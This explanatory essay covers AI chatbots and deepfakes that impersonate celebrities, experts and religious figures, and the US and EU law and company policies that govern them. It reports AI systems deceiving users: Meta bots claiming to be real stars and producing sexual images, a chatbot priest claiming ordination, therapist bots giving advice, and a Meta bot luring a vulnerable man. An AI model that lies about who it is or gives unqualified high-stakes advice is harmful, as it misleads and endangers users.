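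Most experiments on fake politicians have looked at damage to the politician. Ching and colleagues describe two in which watching a deepfake of a politician making disrespectful or out-of-character statements worsened viewers' attitudes to the politician. In one of them, this happened even though viewers did not find the video credible. These experiments did not test whether a candidate's persona can win people over. The nearest evidence on that question is from the Dutch voting tool, where a famous face did not improve students' responses.

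### Jesus in the confessional

In 2024, a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, installed an AI Jesus in its confessional for two months. About 1,000 people talked to it, and roughly two-thirds of the 230 or so who gave feedback called it a spiritual experience. Respondents had chosen both to go in and to fill in a form afterwards, so the share among all visitors may have been lower.

Chatbots speaking as the Hindu god Krishna have caused more concern. In 2023, the technology publication Rest of World found that some told users it could be right to kill in the name of duty. In the Bhagavad Gita, the scripture these bots draw on, Krishna urges a warrior to fight. Teachers have explained that passage to believers for centuries, but a chatbot may repeat the instruction without explaining it to a user who asks about a quarrel with a neighbour.

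Like the therapist characters, some religious bots claim a professional role rather than the identity of a real person. In April 2024, the American group Catholic Answers introduced Father Justin, an invented priest who told users that he was really ordained and offered one of them absolution. After complaints, the group removed his title and collar within days.

The best measurements come from studies of robots. Mindar, a robot at a temple in Kyoto, delivers sermons as Kannon, the Buddhist figure of compassion. Joshua Conrad Jackson, Kai Chi Yam and colleagues studied visitors there and ran a randomised experiment in a Taoist temple. People found robot preachers less credible than human ones, and those who heard a robot showed less religious commitment afterwards. A sacred identity evidently did not make up for being a machine. But the studies compared robots with human preachers, so a robot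 speaking as Kannon might still have outperformed one with no identity.

### Copies that the expert approved

An AI copy that a doctor or coach sells of herself avoids the worst problems of the fake videos, because she has chosen its source material and usually speaks within her own field. Sellers promise advice based on the expert's books and talks, at any hour and at a lower price than a private session. They also commonly describe the service as educational and exclude diagnosis, treatment or personal financial advice. Customers therefore pay for the expert's judgment on their problem, but under the terms they do not receive it.

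These businesses mostly publicise figures on their reach and income, which don't show whether the advice works. There seem to be no published trials comparing outcomes for clients of an expert's AI copy with those for people who used an ordinary chatbot, and no systematic count of complaints.

Hospitals may provide better evidence, since they can follow patients. Baydili and colleagues mention research by Sun and colleagues that compared ordinary patient education with versions in a cloned voice, either the physician's or the patient's own. In such materials, a hospital could control the script, as Yoon's staff did. An interactive copy would need a tougher test, such as holding long conversations like Hengesbach and Winters' and having the expert mark every answer in the transcripts that she would not have given.

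### Meta's unauthorised stars

Meta's celebrity chatbots mostly flirted rather than gave advice, but they show that a copy can insist it is the real person. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of bots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that used the names and likenesses of stars such as Swift, Scarlett Johansson and Selena Gomez. Over several weeks of testing, the bots often insisted they were the real people, made sexual advances and invited the tester to meet them. Some generated intimate pictures of the stars, and a bot of a 16-year-old actor produced a lifelike shirtless image of him.

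Users made many of the bots with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee made at least three, including two of Swift. People interacted more than 10 million times with that employee's bots, which also included invented characters.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the employee's bots were for product testing. He said the tools should not have produced the intimate images or any pictures of child celebrities, and blamed failures to enforce company policy. Meta's rules prohibited direct impersonation, but Stone said celebrity characters were acceptable if the company labelled them as parodies. Some had no such label, and a label does little for a user when the bot claims to be Taylor Swift. Meta deleted about a dozen of the bots shortly before Reuters published its story.

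OECD's *Meta's AI Chatbots Impersonate Celebrities and Generate Sexualized Content Without Consent* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the harm mainly as a violation of the celebrities' rights. That month, Reuters had also reported the death of a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive difficulties, who fell on his way to New York after a Meta chatbot invited him there. The bot was a variant of Billie, the character Meta had created with Kendall Jenner. By then its profile showed another woman's face, so there is little reason to think he was responding to Jenner. He seems to have believed a real woman was waiting for him, which an invented character can also make someone believe.

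### What the sellers could count

Some links that Full Fact found alongside the fake doctors ended in a referral code, which businesses use to record who sent them a customer. Wellness Nest pays people to bring in buyers, but it told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it. Full Fact also found a blog that explained how to earn money from the company with deepfake videos, including how to choose whom to impersonate.

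The views show that the fakes reached people, a victim's bank statement can show a loss, and instructions for choosing a face are good evidence of intent. None of these shows how many customers bought because of the face. Referral codes could help with that if a seller used the same script with a real professor and an invented one, and showed the two videos to similar audiences. Suppose the real professor's video sold 100 bottles and the invented one's sold 60. The share of sales due to his identity would be:

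(100 − 60) ÷ 100 = 0.4

Online sellers routinely compare ads in this way, so someone may already have the figures. Full Fact asked Wellness Nest whether the links had led to any sales, and the company did not say.

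## Who may lend out a voice, a face or a character?

Neither David Taylor-Robinson, whose likeness was used to advertise a probiotic, nor Taylor Swift, whose likeness was used to flirt with strangers on Facebook, agreed to that use. In the United States, people whose identity is copied can object to the use itself, to the false impression that they endorsed something, or to both. The owner of a fictional character may also have a copyright claim. These claims can belong to different people, so a company may need permission from several of them to use one familiar figure for a chatbot.

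### What each claim protects

The *right of publicity* is a person's right to control commercial use of their name, voice and likeness. Many states recognize it, but federal law does not. Under the version that California's judges developed, a person must show that the defendant used their identity without consent, gained from using it and caused them harm. They don't have to show that anyone was deceived, so a shop that prints a singer's face on mugs can lose a case even if every buyer knows the singer had nothing to do with the mugs.

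*False endorsement*, which comes from the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, does depend on deception. The Act, as quoted in WIPO's *Can Distinctiveness of Musical Indentity be Protected under U.S. Law?* (2007), makes a business liable if it uses a name, symbol or misleading description that is likely to deceive people about whether somebody sponsors or approves of its goods. The celebrity can sue, and so can heirs or a company that owns the identity.

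Courts sometimes measure this deception with surveys. In a case over T-shirts with Bob Marley's image, one group of people saw a Marley shirt and another saw a shirt with a different man with dreadlocks. Both groups then said who they thought had given permission for it. According to *None but Bob Marley’s heirs can free our minds* (2015), 37% of the first group named the man on the shirt or his heirs or agents, compared with 20% of the second. Marley's image therefore accounted for about:

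37% − 20% = 17 percentage points

The survey measured what people believed about permission, not whether they trusted the seller more.

In *Fifty-Six Hope Road Music v. A.V.E.L.A* (2015), many survey respondents thought the law required permission from the person pictured. This makes the evidence slightly circular, because people who assume that a famous face needs a licence will count as deceived whenever a seller doesn't have one. The Ninth Circuit declined to consider why respondents held their beliefs and upheld the verdict. This federal appeals court covers California and other western states, so it decides many disputes about entertainers.

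Copyright protects a fictional character who has distinctive traits and remains recognisable from one work to the next. The owner, usually a studio or publisher, can object to a copy even if nobody thinks it is official. Copyright does not protect a voice, so two singers had to rely on other claims.

### Singers who would not do commercials

In 1985, Ford and its advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, made 19 television commercials using popular songs of the 1970s. They hoped to make "an emotional connection" with young professionals by reminding them of college. For ten of the songs, the agency could not get the original singer, so it used a sound-alike.

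One of the singers was Bette Midler, whose manager said she was not interested. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been Midler's backing singer for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Several of Hedwig's friends thought they were hearing Midler. The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial did not use Midler's name or picture.

Midler won on appeal in the Ninth Circuit's *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). The judges relied on the right that earlier courts had developed, and wrote that "to impersonate her voice is to pirate her identity". California's publicity statute didn't apply because it covers the use of a person's own voice, and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. The judges limited their ruling to sellers who deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product.

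The singer Tom Waits had a similar dispute with Frito-Lay, which broadcast a radio advertisement for Doritos with an imitation of his raspy voice. Waits had spoken out against commercials since the 1970s. In *Copyright*, an account of the case, he says he realised that anyone who recognised the voice would think he had agreed to advertise the crisps. He sued over the imitation and the false endorsement.

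A jury awarded Tom Waits $2.6 million in damages and lawyers' fees, according to the text of *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc* (1992) on vLex, a legal database. The Ninth Circuit largely upheld the award but struck out $100,000 for false endorsement because it compensated him twice for the same injury. Claims for false endorsement and voice misappropriation often overlap in this way when an advertiser imitates a celebrity convincingly.

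### Robots in a game show and an airport bar

Vanna White turned the letters on the game show Wheel of Fortune. A Samsung advertisement for video recorders showed a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewellery beside a similar game board, with a caption about the longest-running game show of 2012. White had not agreed to the advertisement and was not paid for it.

In *White v. Samsung Electronics America Inc* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that a robot in a Samsung advertisement was not Vanna White's "likeness" under the California statute, because it had a mechanical face. But the majority also held that Samsung could have taken her identity without using her name, face or voice. As an example, the judges described a bald robot in a red basketball uniform, numbered 23, dunking a ball with its tongue out, which they said any sports fan would recognize as Michael Jordan.

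White's false endorsement claim was weaker. She had no evidence that anybody was confused, and the figure was plainly a robot. The court still let a jury decide, partly because Samsung had paid the other celebrities in the ad series, so readers might have assumed it was paying her too. The court rejected Samsung's parody defence because the joke was secondary to selling video recorders. *J385*, a University of Oregon course page on communication law, lists the eventual jury award as $403,000, close to the $400,000 it gives for Midler.

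The majority also cited an earlier ruling that a company had used the television host Johnny Carson's identity by selling "Here's Johnny" portable toilets. Even a text-only chatbot, with no cloned voice or face, might therefore infringe the right of publicity by promoting a product with a celebrity's catchphrases, at least where courts follow these rulings.

Judge Alex Kozinski thought the White decision went too far. In his 1993 dissent, quoted in *Old Kozinski opinion* (Vogele, 2004), he warned that "overprotecting intellectual property is as harmful as underprotecting it" and argued that culture grows as creators build on earlier work. His objection has some force against a right that covers anything that brings a celebrity to mind, because an artist or programmer cannot easily tell in advance what will remind people of one.

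In another case, an actor and a studio each had rights in the same figure. George Wendt and John Ratzenberger played Norm and Cliff, regulars at the bar in the television comedy Cheers. The company Host opened Cheers-themed bars in airports and put two robots in each, one overweight and the other dressed as a mailman. According to FindLaw's *A Man and His Animatronic Robot*, Host had licensed the characters from Paramount, the studio that owned them, but had not asked the actors.

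Host and Paramount argued that the robots evoked the characters, not the actors who played them, according to the law review article *It's a Little Known Fact*. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 1997, holding that actors do not lose control of their likenesses by playing a role. In 2000 the Supreme Court declined to hear Paramount's appeal. The Los Angeles Times' *Paramount’s Claim for Character Ownership in ‘Cheers’ Case Rejected* called this a victory for actors, although declining an appeal does not mean the justices agreed with the ruling. The parties later settled, so no jury decided how much the robot resembled Wendt himself rather than his character, Norm.

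The studio would probably have the main claim over the film mentor who advised the woman about her tablets, because the chatbot uses his name, manner and sayings. If the app's company gave the chatbot a clone of the actor's voice, it might need the actor's permission too. The same could apply to ElevenLabs' Megatron if its synthetic voice resembles a particular actor's. The screenwriter who wrote the mentor's sayings would usually have no claim, since studios normally own the scripts they commission.

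### Sky, Lovo and Disney

In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. Many people thought one of its voices, Sky, sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her*. Johansson said that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had asked her the previous September to voice the system and that she had declined. On the day of the demonstration, he posted the word "her". OpenAI withdrew Sky but said the voice belonged to another actress, whom it had hired before approaching Johansson. It also said it had not asked that actress to imitate Johansson.

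Johansson refused, as Midler had, but the Midler ruling requires deliberate imitation. If OpenAI's account is right, Johansson would have had a much weaker case than Midler, even if the voices sounded alike. Altman's post would have helped her, since it suggests he at least welcomed the comparison. She did not sue, so no court considered the evidence.

Johansson also said Altman had told her that people would find her voice comforting. His remark comes close to describing the borrowed trust he wanted to use.

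The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, a speech-synthesis company. They had sold recordings to clients through Fiverr, a site for freelance work. They allege that the clients worked for Lovo and described the recordings as research or test material, and that Lovo then sold clones of the actors' voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. Lehrman discovered the copying when he heard a chatbot speak in his voice on a podcast about AI and Hollywood.

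In July 2025, a federal judge in New York let the actors pursue claims for breach of contract and under the state's civil rights and consumer protection laws. He dismissed the federal trademark claims and most of the copyright claims. Lovo's customers bought the voices for their sound and did not know whose they were, so it was hard to argue that the voices implied an endorsement. Waits, however, was famous enough for listeners to infer that he had agreed to one.

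In September 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI remove chatbots based on Disney characters, and the company took them down. Disney said the chatbots infringed its copyrights and trademarks. It also said that some were sexually exploitative and dangerous to children, and that this damaged its reputation with families.

The removal may well have protected some children, but no studio could demand the same for characters that users invented. Disney can also license its characters to a chatbot company whenever it likes.

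### LeBron James and the betting app

In November 2026, an app called Bron, which helps people research sports bets, ran an advertisement showing an AI-generated version of the basketball player LeBron James sitting in a locker room and scrolling through bets on National Basketball Association (NBA) games. According to Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026), the figure had James's tattoos and voice and wore a No. 23 jersey with his nickname, "Bron", on it.

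James sued the app's operator, PlayVision, and its two founders in Manhattan on November 17. EconoTimes' *LeBron James Sues PlayVision Over AI Ad Allegedly Using His Likeness* (2026) reports his claim that the video drew about a million views on X in its first day. After a letter from his lawyers on November 5, PlayVision had taken the video down and promised to rename the app, but copies of the video remained online. The following account of who was harmed relies on James's allegations, which no court has tested.

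| Alleged harm | Claim that covers it | Who can bring it |
|---|---|---|
| PlayVision used James's face, voice and nickname without paying him | Right of publicity | James |
| Viewers may think that he backs the app | False endorsement | James |
| The app's name may suggest a connection with him | Trademark and false endorsement | James or whoever owns the trademark |
| The video also shows Luka Dončić, a former teammate | Right of publicity and perhaps false endorsement | Dončić |
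| A viewer subscribes, or loses a bet, because of James | None of these | Nobody, under these claims |

CBS News' *LeBron James sues makers of AI sports-betting app* (2026) describes the suit as based on publicity rights and trademarks. Character copyright is not involved because James is a real person. It could have mattered if the advertisement had copied one of his film roles.

PlayVision might argue that viewers could tell the video was a joke. This would weaken the false endorsement claim, but the right of publicity does not require deception. The defence also failed in White's case, where the joke was used to sell a product. The figure of James was far more realistic than Samsung's robot, and basketball bets are more closely related to what made James famous than video recorders were to what made White famous.

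The suggestion that James considers betting on NBA games is a separate harm, since the league prohibits players from placing such bets. It could damage his reputation with people who never download the app. He also has an exclusive agreement with Polymarket, which runs prediction markets, and his lawyers cite it as evidence of what his endorsement is worth.

James wants the fair market value of the use of his name, along with PlayVision's earnings, punitive damages and a court order. The judges in Midler's case likewise valued her voice at the market rate for her to sing the commercial. By this measure, more famous people receive more compensation. A viewer who paid for a subscription because he trusted James would receive nothing from the award.

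The viewer is no better off under the Lanham Act's rules on false advertising. In Lexmark v. Static Control (2014), the Supreme Court said that a plaintiff must have suffered damage to a commercial interest, such as sales or business reputation. A consumer who was tricked into a disappointing purchase therefore cannot sue under these rules, even though courts use evidence about what the public believed. The viewer would have to look to consumer protection law, much as the plaintiff in Garcia v. Character Technologies relied on claims unrelated to who owned the character Daenerys.

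### State laws on digital replicas

Older publicity laws were not written for software that can generate a person's voice. It is unclear whether a clone counts as the person's own voice or as an imitation like Hedwig's under the California statute in Midler's case. *Is This Real?*, a law firm's guide from September 2026, describes a growing number of state laws that impose civil or criminal liability for AI copies of real people.

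Tennessee passed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, in 2024. It protects a recognisable voice whether real or simulated, which removes the difficulty Midler faced. It also applies to software whose main purpose is to make unauthorised copies of particular people. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists under contract to them.

California's two laws from 2024 are narrower. One covers performers who had neither a lawyer nor a union representing them in a deal. It makes a contract term unenforceable if the term lets a company replace the performer's work with a digital replica but lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The other requires permission from a dead person's rights holders to use a replica of that person in films, recordings and similar works, and sets damages of at least $10,000 for violations.

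New York has long prohibited using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and Lehrman and Sage relied on this law. A 2020 law also protects performers for 40 years after death. As first passed, it allowed some digital replicas of dead performers if the producer included a conspicuous disclaimer. New York has also restricted contract terms on digital replicas in much the same way as California.

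A persona available nationwide may therefore be legal in one state but not another. In July 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law because existing laws were too narrow and inconsistent, according to the *No Fakes Act* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki.

### The NO FAKES Act

The main federal proposal is the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act, or NO FAKES Act. The text prepared for the Senate Judiciary Committee, *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), defines a *digital replica* as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as the voice or visual likeness of an individual, meaning any human being, living or dead, famous or not.

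The bill would make it unlawful to distribute a replica without the right holder's permission. It would also cover products designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of specific people. Someone who distributes a replica would be liable only if they knew it was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. An online platform would generally be liable only after receiving a notice or court order.

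The minimum awards matter for people like Taylor-Robinson, a professor of public health. Unlike James, he has no market price for endorsing a probiotic, so he would have trouble proving his losses. The bill would entitle him to at least $5,000 per work from an individual and $25,000 from a company. Anyone with larger losses could claim those instead, plus the profits from the replica.

A living person could license the right for up to ten years at a time but could not sell it outright. The licence would have to be in writing and include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A licence for a child would last at most five years, end at 18 and need a court's approval. These limits would not apply to licences under a union agreement that covers replicas.

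The right would last for ten years after a person's death. Heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed recent authorised use. Keeping an old recording on sale would count as use. Elvis Presley died in 1977, so his heirs could control replicas of him until 2047 as long as his records stayed on sale and the heirs filed each renewal.

The bill exempts replicas in news reports if they are relevant to the story, and in genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. Documentaries and biographical works may also use replicas, unless doing so creates a false impression that the recording is authentic. None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas.

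The bill protects only voices and visual likenesses, so many chatbots would fall outside it. A text-only imitation of Patrick Mahomes would not be a digital replica, even if it offered a teenager marijuana gummies. The film mentor is fictional, so a chatbot playing him would be a digital replica only if it realistically copied the actor's voice or face.

### What the critics and sponsors dispute

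In *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The foundation had criticised the 2025 version for encouraging automated filters, making toolmakers liable and letting complainants unmask anonymous users, and those provisions remain in some form. After a valid notice, for example, a site that hosts user uploads would have to remove matching copies as well as the reported one, and a court clerk could order the site, without a judge's review, to identify the uploader.

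The penalties give platforms a reason to remove material when they are unsure. A platform that had not made a good-faith effort to comply could owe $5,000 for each display or copy of a replica, up to $750,000 per work. It would reach the maximum after:

$750,000 ÷ $5,000 = 150 displays or copies

In Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that a popular video could pass that number within minutes, while a platform loses very little by taking down one lawful parody. She also called the procedure for disputing a removal unworkable.

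The sponsors' answer includes that procedure. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, presents it as a protection for free speech, alongside the exclusions and an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions. Chris Coons, the lead sponsor, told Roll Call the bill was a "real compromise". Anyone who knowingly sent a false complaint would owe at least $25,000, which should deter some abuse.

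Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, explains that an uploader could file a counter-notice and get the material back if nobody sued within 14 days. But the platform could apparently choose to leave it down, because *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), by the law firm Manatt, quotes the condition that the platform "opts to replace" the material. The uploader would also need a notarised signature, while the complainant could sign electronically. The uploader would have to give contact details, which the complainant would receive.

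This might not be much use to a satirist who wanted to stay anonymous, or whose joke was about next week's election. The sponsors have written a real exception for satire, but Bos is probably right that platforms would remove some satire anyway. The foundation's charge of censorship is harder to judge, because it depends on how often people would send bad complaints and how carefully platforms would read them.

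The technology industry is divided over the NO FAKES Act, though TikTok and YouTube support it. An open letter from the performers' union SAG-AFTRA supporting the bill has more than 16,000 signatures. The Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on June 18, 2026, although four senators, including Ted Cruz of Texas, expressed reservations. Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026) quotes Coons saying that the bill would protect an eighth-grader as well as Taylor Swift. The bill reached the Senate's calendar on June 24 (BillTrack50, 2026).

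Cruz then blocked the bill on the Senate floor on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). One senator can do this when supporters try to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a full debate and vote. Cruz reportedly also blocked the bill in November, but the September objection is better documented. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

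The bill would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, with several exceptions, including one for claims that existed on January 2, 2025, the day after California's replica laws took effect. Companies would still have to deal with those laws and Tennessee's, so Bos has a point that the bill does not create a uniform national standard.

### What a licence does for the listener

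Under the NO FAKES Act, telling people that a replica is AI-generated would not be a defence if the person it copied sued. Someone with that person's permission would not have to tell people anything. Whether the right holder could sue would therefore depend on permission and not on what the listener knew or believed.

This makes sense for a property right. James did not agree to appear in PlayVision's advertisement, and an "AI" caption would not have changed that. But a licence, which would solve his problem, does not help listeners judge whether to trust what they hear. If Johansson had accepted OpenAI's offer, her voice would have been just as comforting and the answers no more accurate.

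The same is true of the fake videos of Hilary Jones, the British television doctor. Suppose he had licensed his likeness to the supplement seller, which then used it to make the same false claim about high blood pressure. He could no longer complain that somebody had taken his identity, but a viewer who believed the claim would still have untreated high blood pressure. Advertising rules might protect her, but publicity rights would not.

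*NO FAKES Act Introduced in Senate*, from Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, warns that the bill permits licences so broad that people could lose control of their own voices, and that it could make the problem of deceptive replicas worse. A clear right to license makes replicas easier to buy and sell. Listeners may also take a notice such as "officially licensed" to mean that the public figure checked the answers, though the contract may have covered only the sound of the voice.

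Licensing gives listeners some indirect protection, because a figure with a reputation to lose may refuse bad uses. James would presumably not have approved a video that showed him considering bets on his own league. Owners can object too, as Disney did when it complained about Character.AI conversations that could harm children. But an owner who is paid for each subscriber may want users to talk for longer, and the heirs of a long-dead singer have less personal reputation at stake than the singer had. Permission also did not stop Meta's celebrity characters from disparaging the stars' own sponsors.

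A careful owner could put limits in the contract. For example, James could license an AI basketball coach on the condition that it never discussed gambling. The bill's requirement to describe the intended uses might encourage such terms. If the coach recommended a bet anyway, James could sue for breach. The user who placed the bet would not be a party to the contract, so they would normally have no right to enforce it.

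## Should a persona limit what a model will advise on?

A *topic limit* is a rule that a model speaking as a persona will not advise on certain subjects, or will drop the persona before advising on them. It could protect users more directly than a licence does.

Lawmakers have seldom limited the topics a persona can advise on. The main American and European rules on chatbots and endorsements concern who seems to be speaking, so they can bar a chatbot from posing as a doctor but still let it give medical advice. AI companies' own written policies go further, though the companies may not always follow them.

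### Rules that protect the listener

American advertising rules already include a version of the idea that a speaker should fit the subject. The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how the agency applies a federal ban on deceptive business practices. They define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. A video of a famous golfer hitting drives counts even if the golfer never speaks. The endorser only has to "appear to be" an individual, so the AI figure of LeBron James scrolling through bets could also count, although James had no part in it.

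An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion. An advertiser may keep using a celebrity's or expert's endorsement only while it has good reason to believe that the person still holds that opinion. In one example, a manufacturer changes the formula of its paint and has to ask a contractor who praised the old version whether they think the same of the new one. An AI copy that recommends products can produce thousands of new endorsements in a day, which makes this checking much harder.

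If an advertisement presents an endorser as an expert, the endorser must have the relevant expertise and must have used it to evaluate the product. An "engineer" who recommends a car misleads buyers if their field is chemical engineering. A doctor who recommends a hearing aid needs substantial experience with hearing, or the advertisement must make the limits of the doctor's expertise clear. By this standard, David Taylor-Robinson's menopause videos would probably have been deceptive even if he had agreed to them, because he specialises in children's health.

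The Commission can therefore act for viewers whom publicity law doesn't protect, although those viewers can't sue under the Guides. But the Guides cover only promotion, and the film mentor isn't selling anything when he tells the woman to stop taking her blood-pressure tablets. Fictional speakers may also fall outside the definition of an endorsement, since it excludes an "obviously fictional dramatization" and few people think a cartoon tiger is giving its own opinion of a cereal.

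The Commission tested advertisements in which satisfied customers described their results, adding either "Results not typical" or a longer, stronger warning. Neither did enough to stop people from thinking the results were typical. The Guides recommend stating what a typical customer gets, such as the amount an average household saves, rather than relying on a disclaimer. Similarly, in the chatbot experiments, a notice worked better when it gave people new information.

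A second American rule, the Federal Trade Commission's *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, has been in force since April 2024. It prohibits falsely posing as a government body, a business or one of their officers in a way likely to affect what people buy. Officers include executives, employees and agents. The rule could therefore cover a fake Elon Musk who claims to speak for Tesla, but probably not a fake film star who speaks only for herself.

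The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, is one of the state's two newer laws on chatbots. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is not human. The operator also needs a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors that the chatbot is an AI and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. According to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*, most of these duties took effect on January 1, 2026, and annual reports will begin in July 2027.

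The law comes closest to limiting topics in its exemption for video games. A game character is exempt only if it keeps to replies about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or other unrelated topics. A studio could avoid the law's duties by building a wizard who talks about dragons and changes the subject when a player mentions her medication. It could also let the wizard talk about anything, as long as the studio meets the duties for companion chatbots.

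The other law is AB 489, the California Legislature's *Health care professions* (2025). It prohibits AI products from using words that imply their health advice comes from a licensed human, and counts each use as a separate violation. It also lets the state's licensing boards enforce existing bans on false professional titles against companies that develop or deploy AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains in its analysis of the bill, *Health care professions* (2025), that those bans protect people from anyone who might exploit them by "appropriating a trusted title". This is close to borrowed trust, except that the listener trusts a profession rather than a particular person.

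The Character.AI character whose description called it "a licensed therapist" is an obvious target for AB 489. The film mentor claims no licence, so he can tell the woman to skip her tablets without breaking that law. A chatbot that speaks as a television surgeon is a harder case. "Doctor" may be part of the character's name, and users know the surgeon is fictional, but some may still trust the advice because of the title.

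In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed only the duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, and only for systems already on the market. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me*, that delay ends on December 2, 2026, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

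The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the article. One prominent notice before the first conversation will usually be enough. Reminders are likely to be necessary where users could be misled, as with health or financial advice, or could become attached, as with AI companions. Both risks are present with the film mentor on the evening the woman mentions her tablets. A chatbot must also identify itself as an AI when a user asks about its nature or seems confused, whereas Meta's chatbots insisted they were Taylor Swift.

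Article 50 separately requires labels on deepfakes, meaning realistic images, audio and video. A text-only imitation of a celebrity therefore needs no such label. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional may use a lighter label that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. When a deepfake is both informative and creative, the European Commission treats it as informative, so the ordinary label applies.

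Article 50 does not limit what a persona may advise. A mentor persona could repeatedly identify itself as an AI and still recommend that a user skip their tablets. In experiments, a plain AI label has done little to reduce a chatbot's influence.

### What the companies allow

Companies that supply language models set terms for the businesses that build on them, and some of these terms limit topics. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits impersonating real people to mislead an audience, but allows clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. It has separate requirements for high-risk recommendations, such as advice to start, stop or adjust a medication. A qualified person must review this advice, and be able to change it, before it reaches anyone who might rely on it.

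General information is exempt from that review, so a mentor built on Anthropic's models could explain how blood-pressure tablets work. But the app's builder could not let him tell the woman to stop taking hers unless a qualified person had reviewed the advice. The exception for fiction would not help the builder, because it is in the rule on impersonation, not the medical requirements.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit impersonation, as well as using people's likenesses without consent in ways that could confuse others about what is authentic. Customers may not offer tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also may not imply that the AI has professional credentials. The policies also prohibit real-money gambling, a ban that would probably cover an AI athlete that recommends bets.

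An earlier version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) treated dead and living figures differently. A product that simulated another person needed either that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "parody", but chatbots that depicted historical public figures needed neither. This distinction makes sense as protection for the people being simulated, since the dead can't be embarrassed. It is less helpful to listeners, who have more trouble checking what a dead person would have said than what a living person would say.

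OpenAI also publishes a specification for how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to follow developers' and users' instructions except in categories that require refusal or "safe completion", meaning a reply that helps only as far as it safely can. A developer's instruction to stay in character therefore does not override these exceptions.

Character.AI's guidelines, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies*, tell users not to seek or provide medical, legal, financial or tax advice on the platform. Its therapist and psychiatrist characters gave such advice anyway, and a rule for users has little effect if the software keeps giving the advice. Meta's demand for parody labels on celebrity characters concerned their identity, not their advice.

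Terms of this kind also protect companies from lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes the lawyer Brenda Leong, who thinks people bear "some level of responsibility" for understanding that a machine is not their doctor or lawyer. Her point is reasonable for adults who use a plain chatbot, but it is weaker when a company presents a character as a therapist and then relies on a clause telling users not to seek a therapist's advice from it.

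### Five policies, three questions

A company that wants its own persona policy to go beyond these terms could rely on disclosure, drop the persona for high-stakes questions, limit each persona to the figure's own field, limit it to topics the figure has approved, or refuse to offer certain identities. Three invented conversations show how these policies differ, but they don't test real products.

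A user who takes blood-pressure tablets asks an AI cartoon bear whether she can take ibuprofen for her back. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some blood-pressure medicines less effective, so the right answer depends on her prescription and her health. Another user asks an AI basketball coach, licensed by a famous player, whether to bet on tonight's game. A student asks an AI Albert Einstein whether black holes exist. Einstein published a paper in 1939 arguing that they could not form in reality, but astronomers have since found many.

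| Policy | Bear asked about ibuprofen | Athlete asked about a bet | Einstein asked about black holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Answers with an AI label | Answers with an AI label | Answers with an AI label, perhaps wrongly |
| Drop the persona when the stakes are high | A plain assistant answers | A plain assistant answers or declines | Answers in character |
| Keep to the figure's field | Declines | May answer, because basketball is his field | Answers in character |
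| Keep to approved topics | Declines unless the studio has approved medicine | Declines unless the athlete has approved betting | Depends on his estate, since he can't approve anything |
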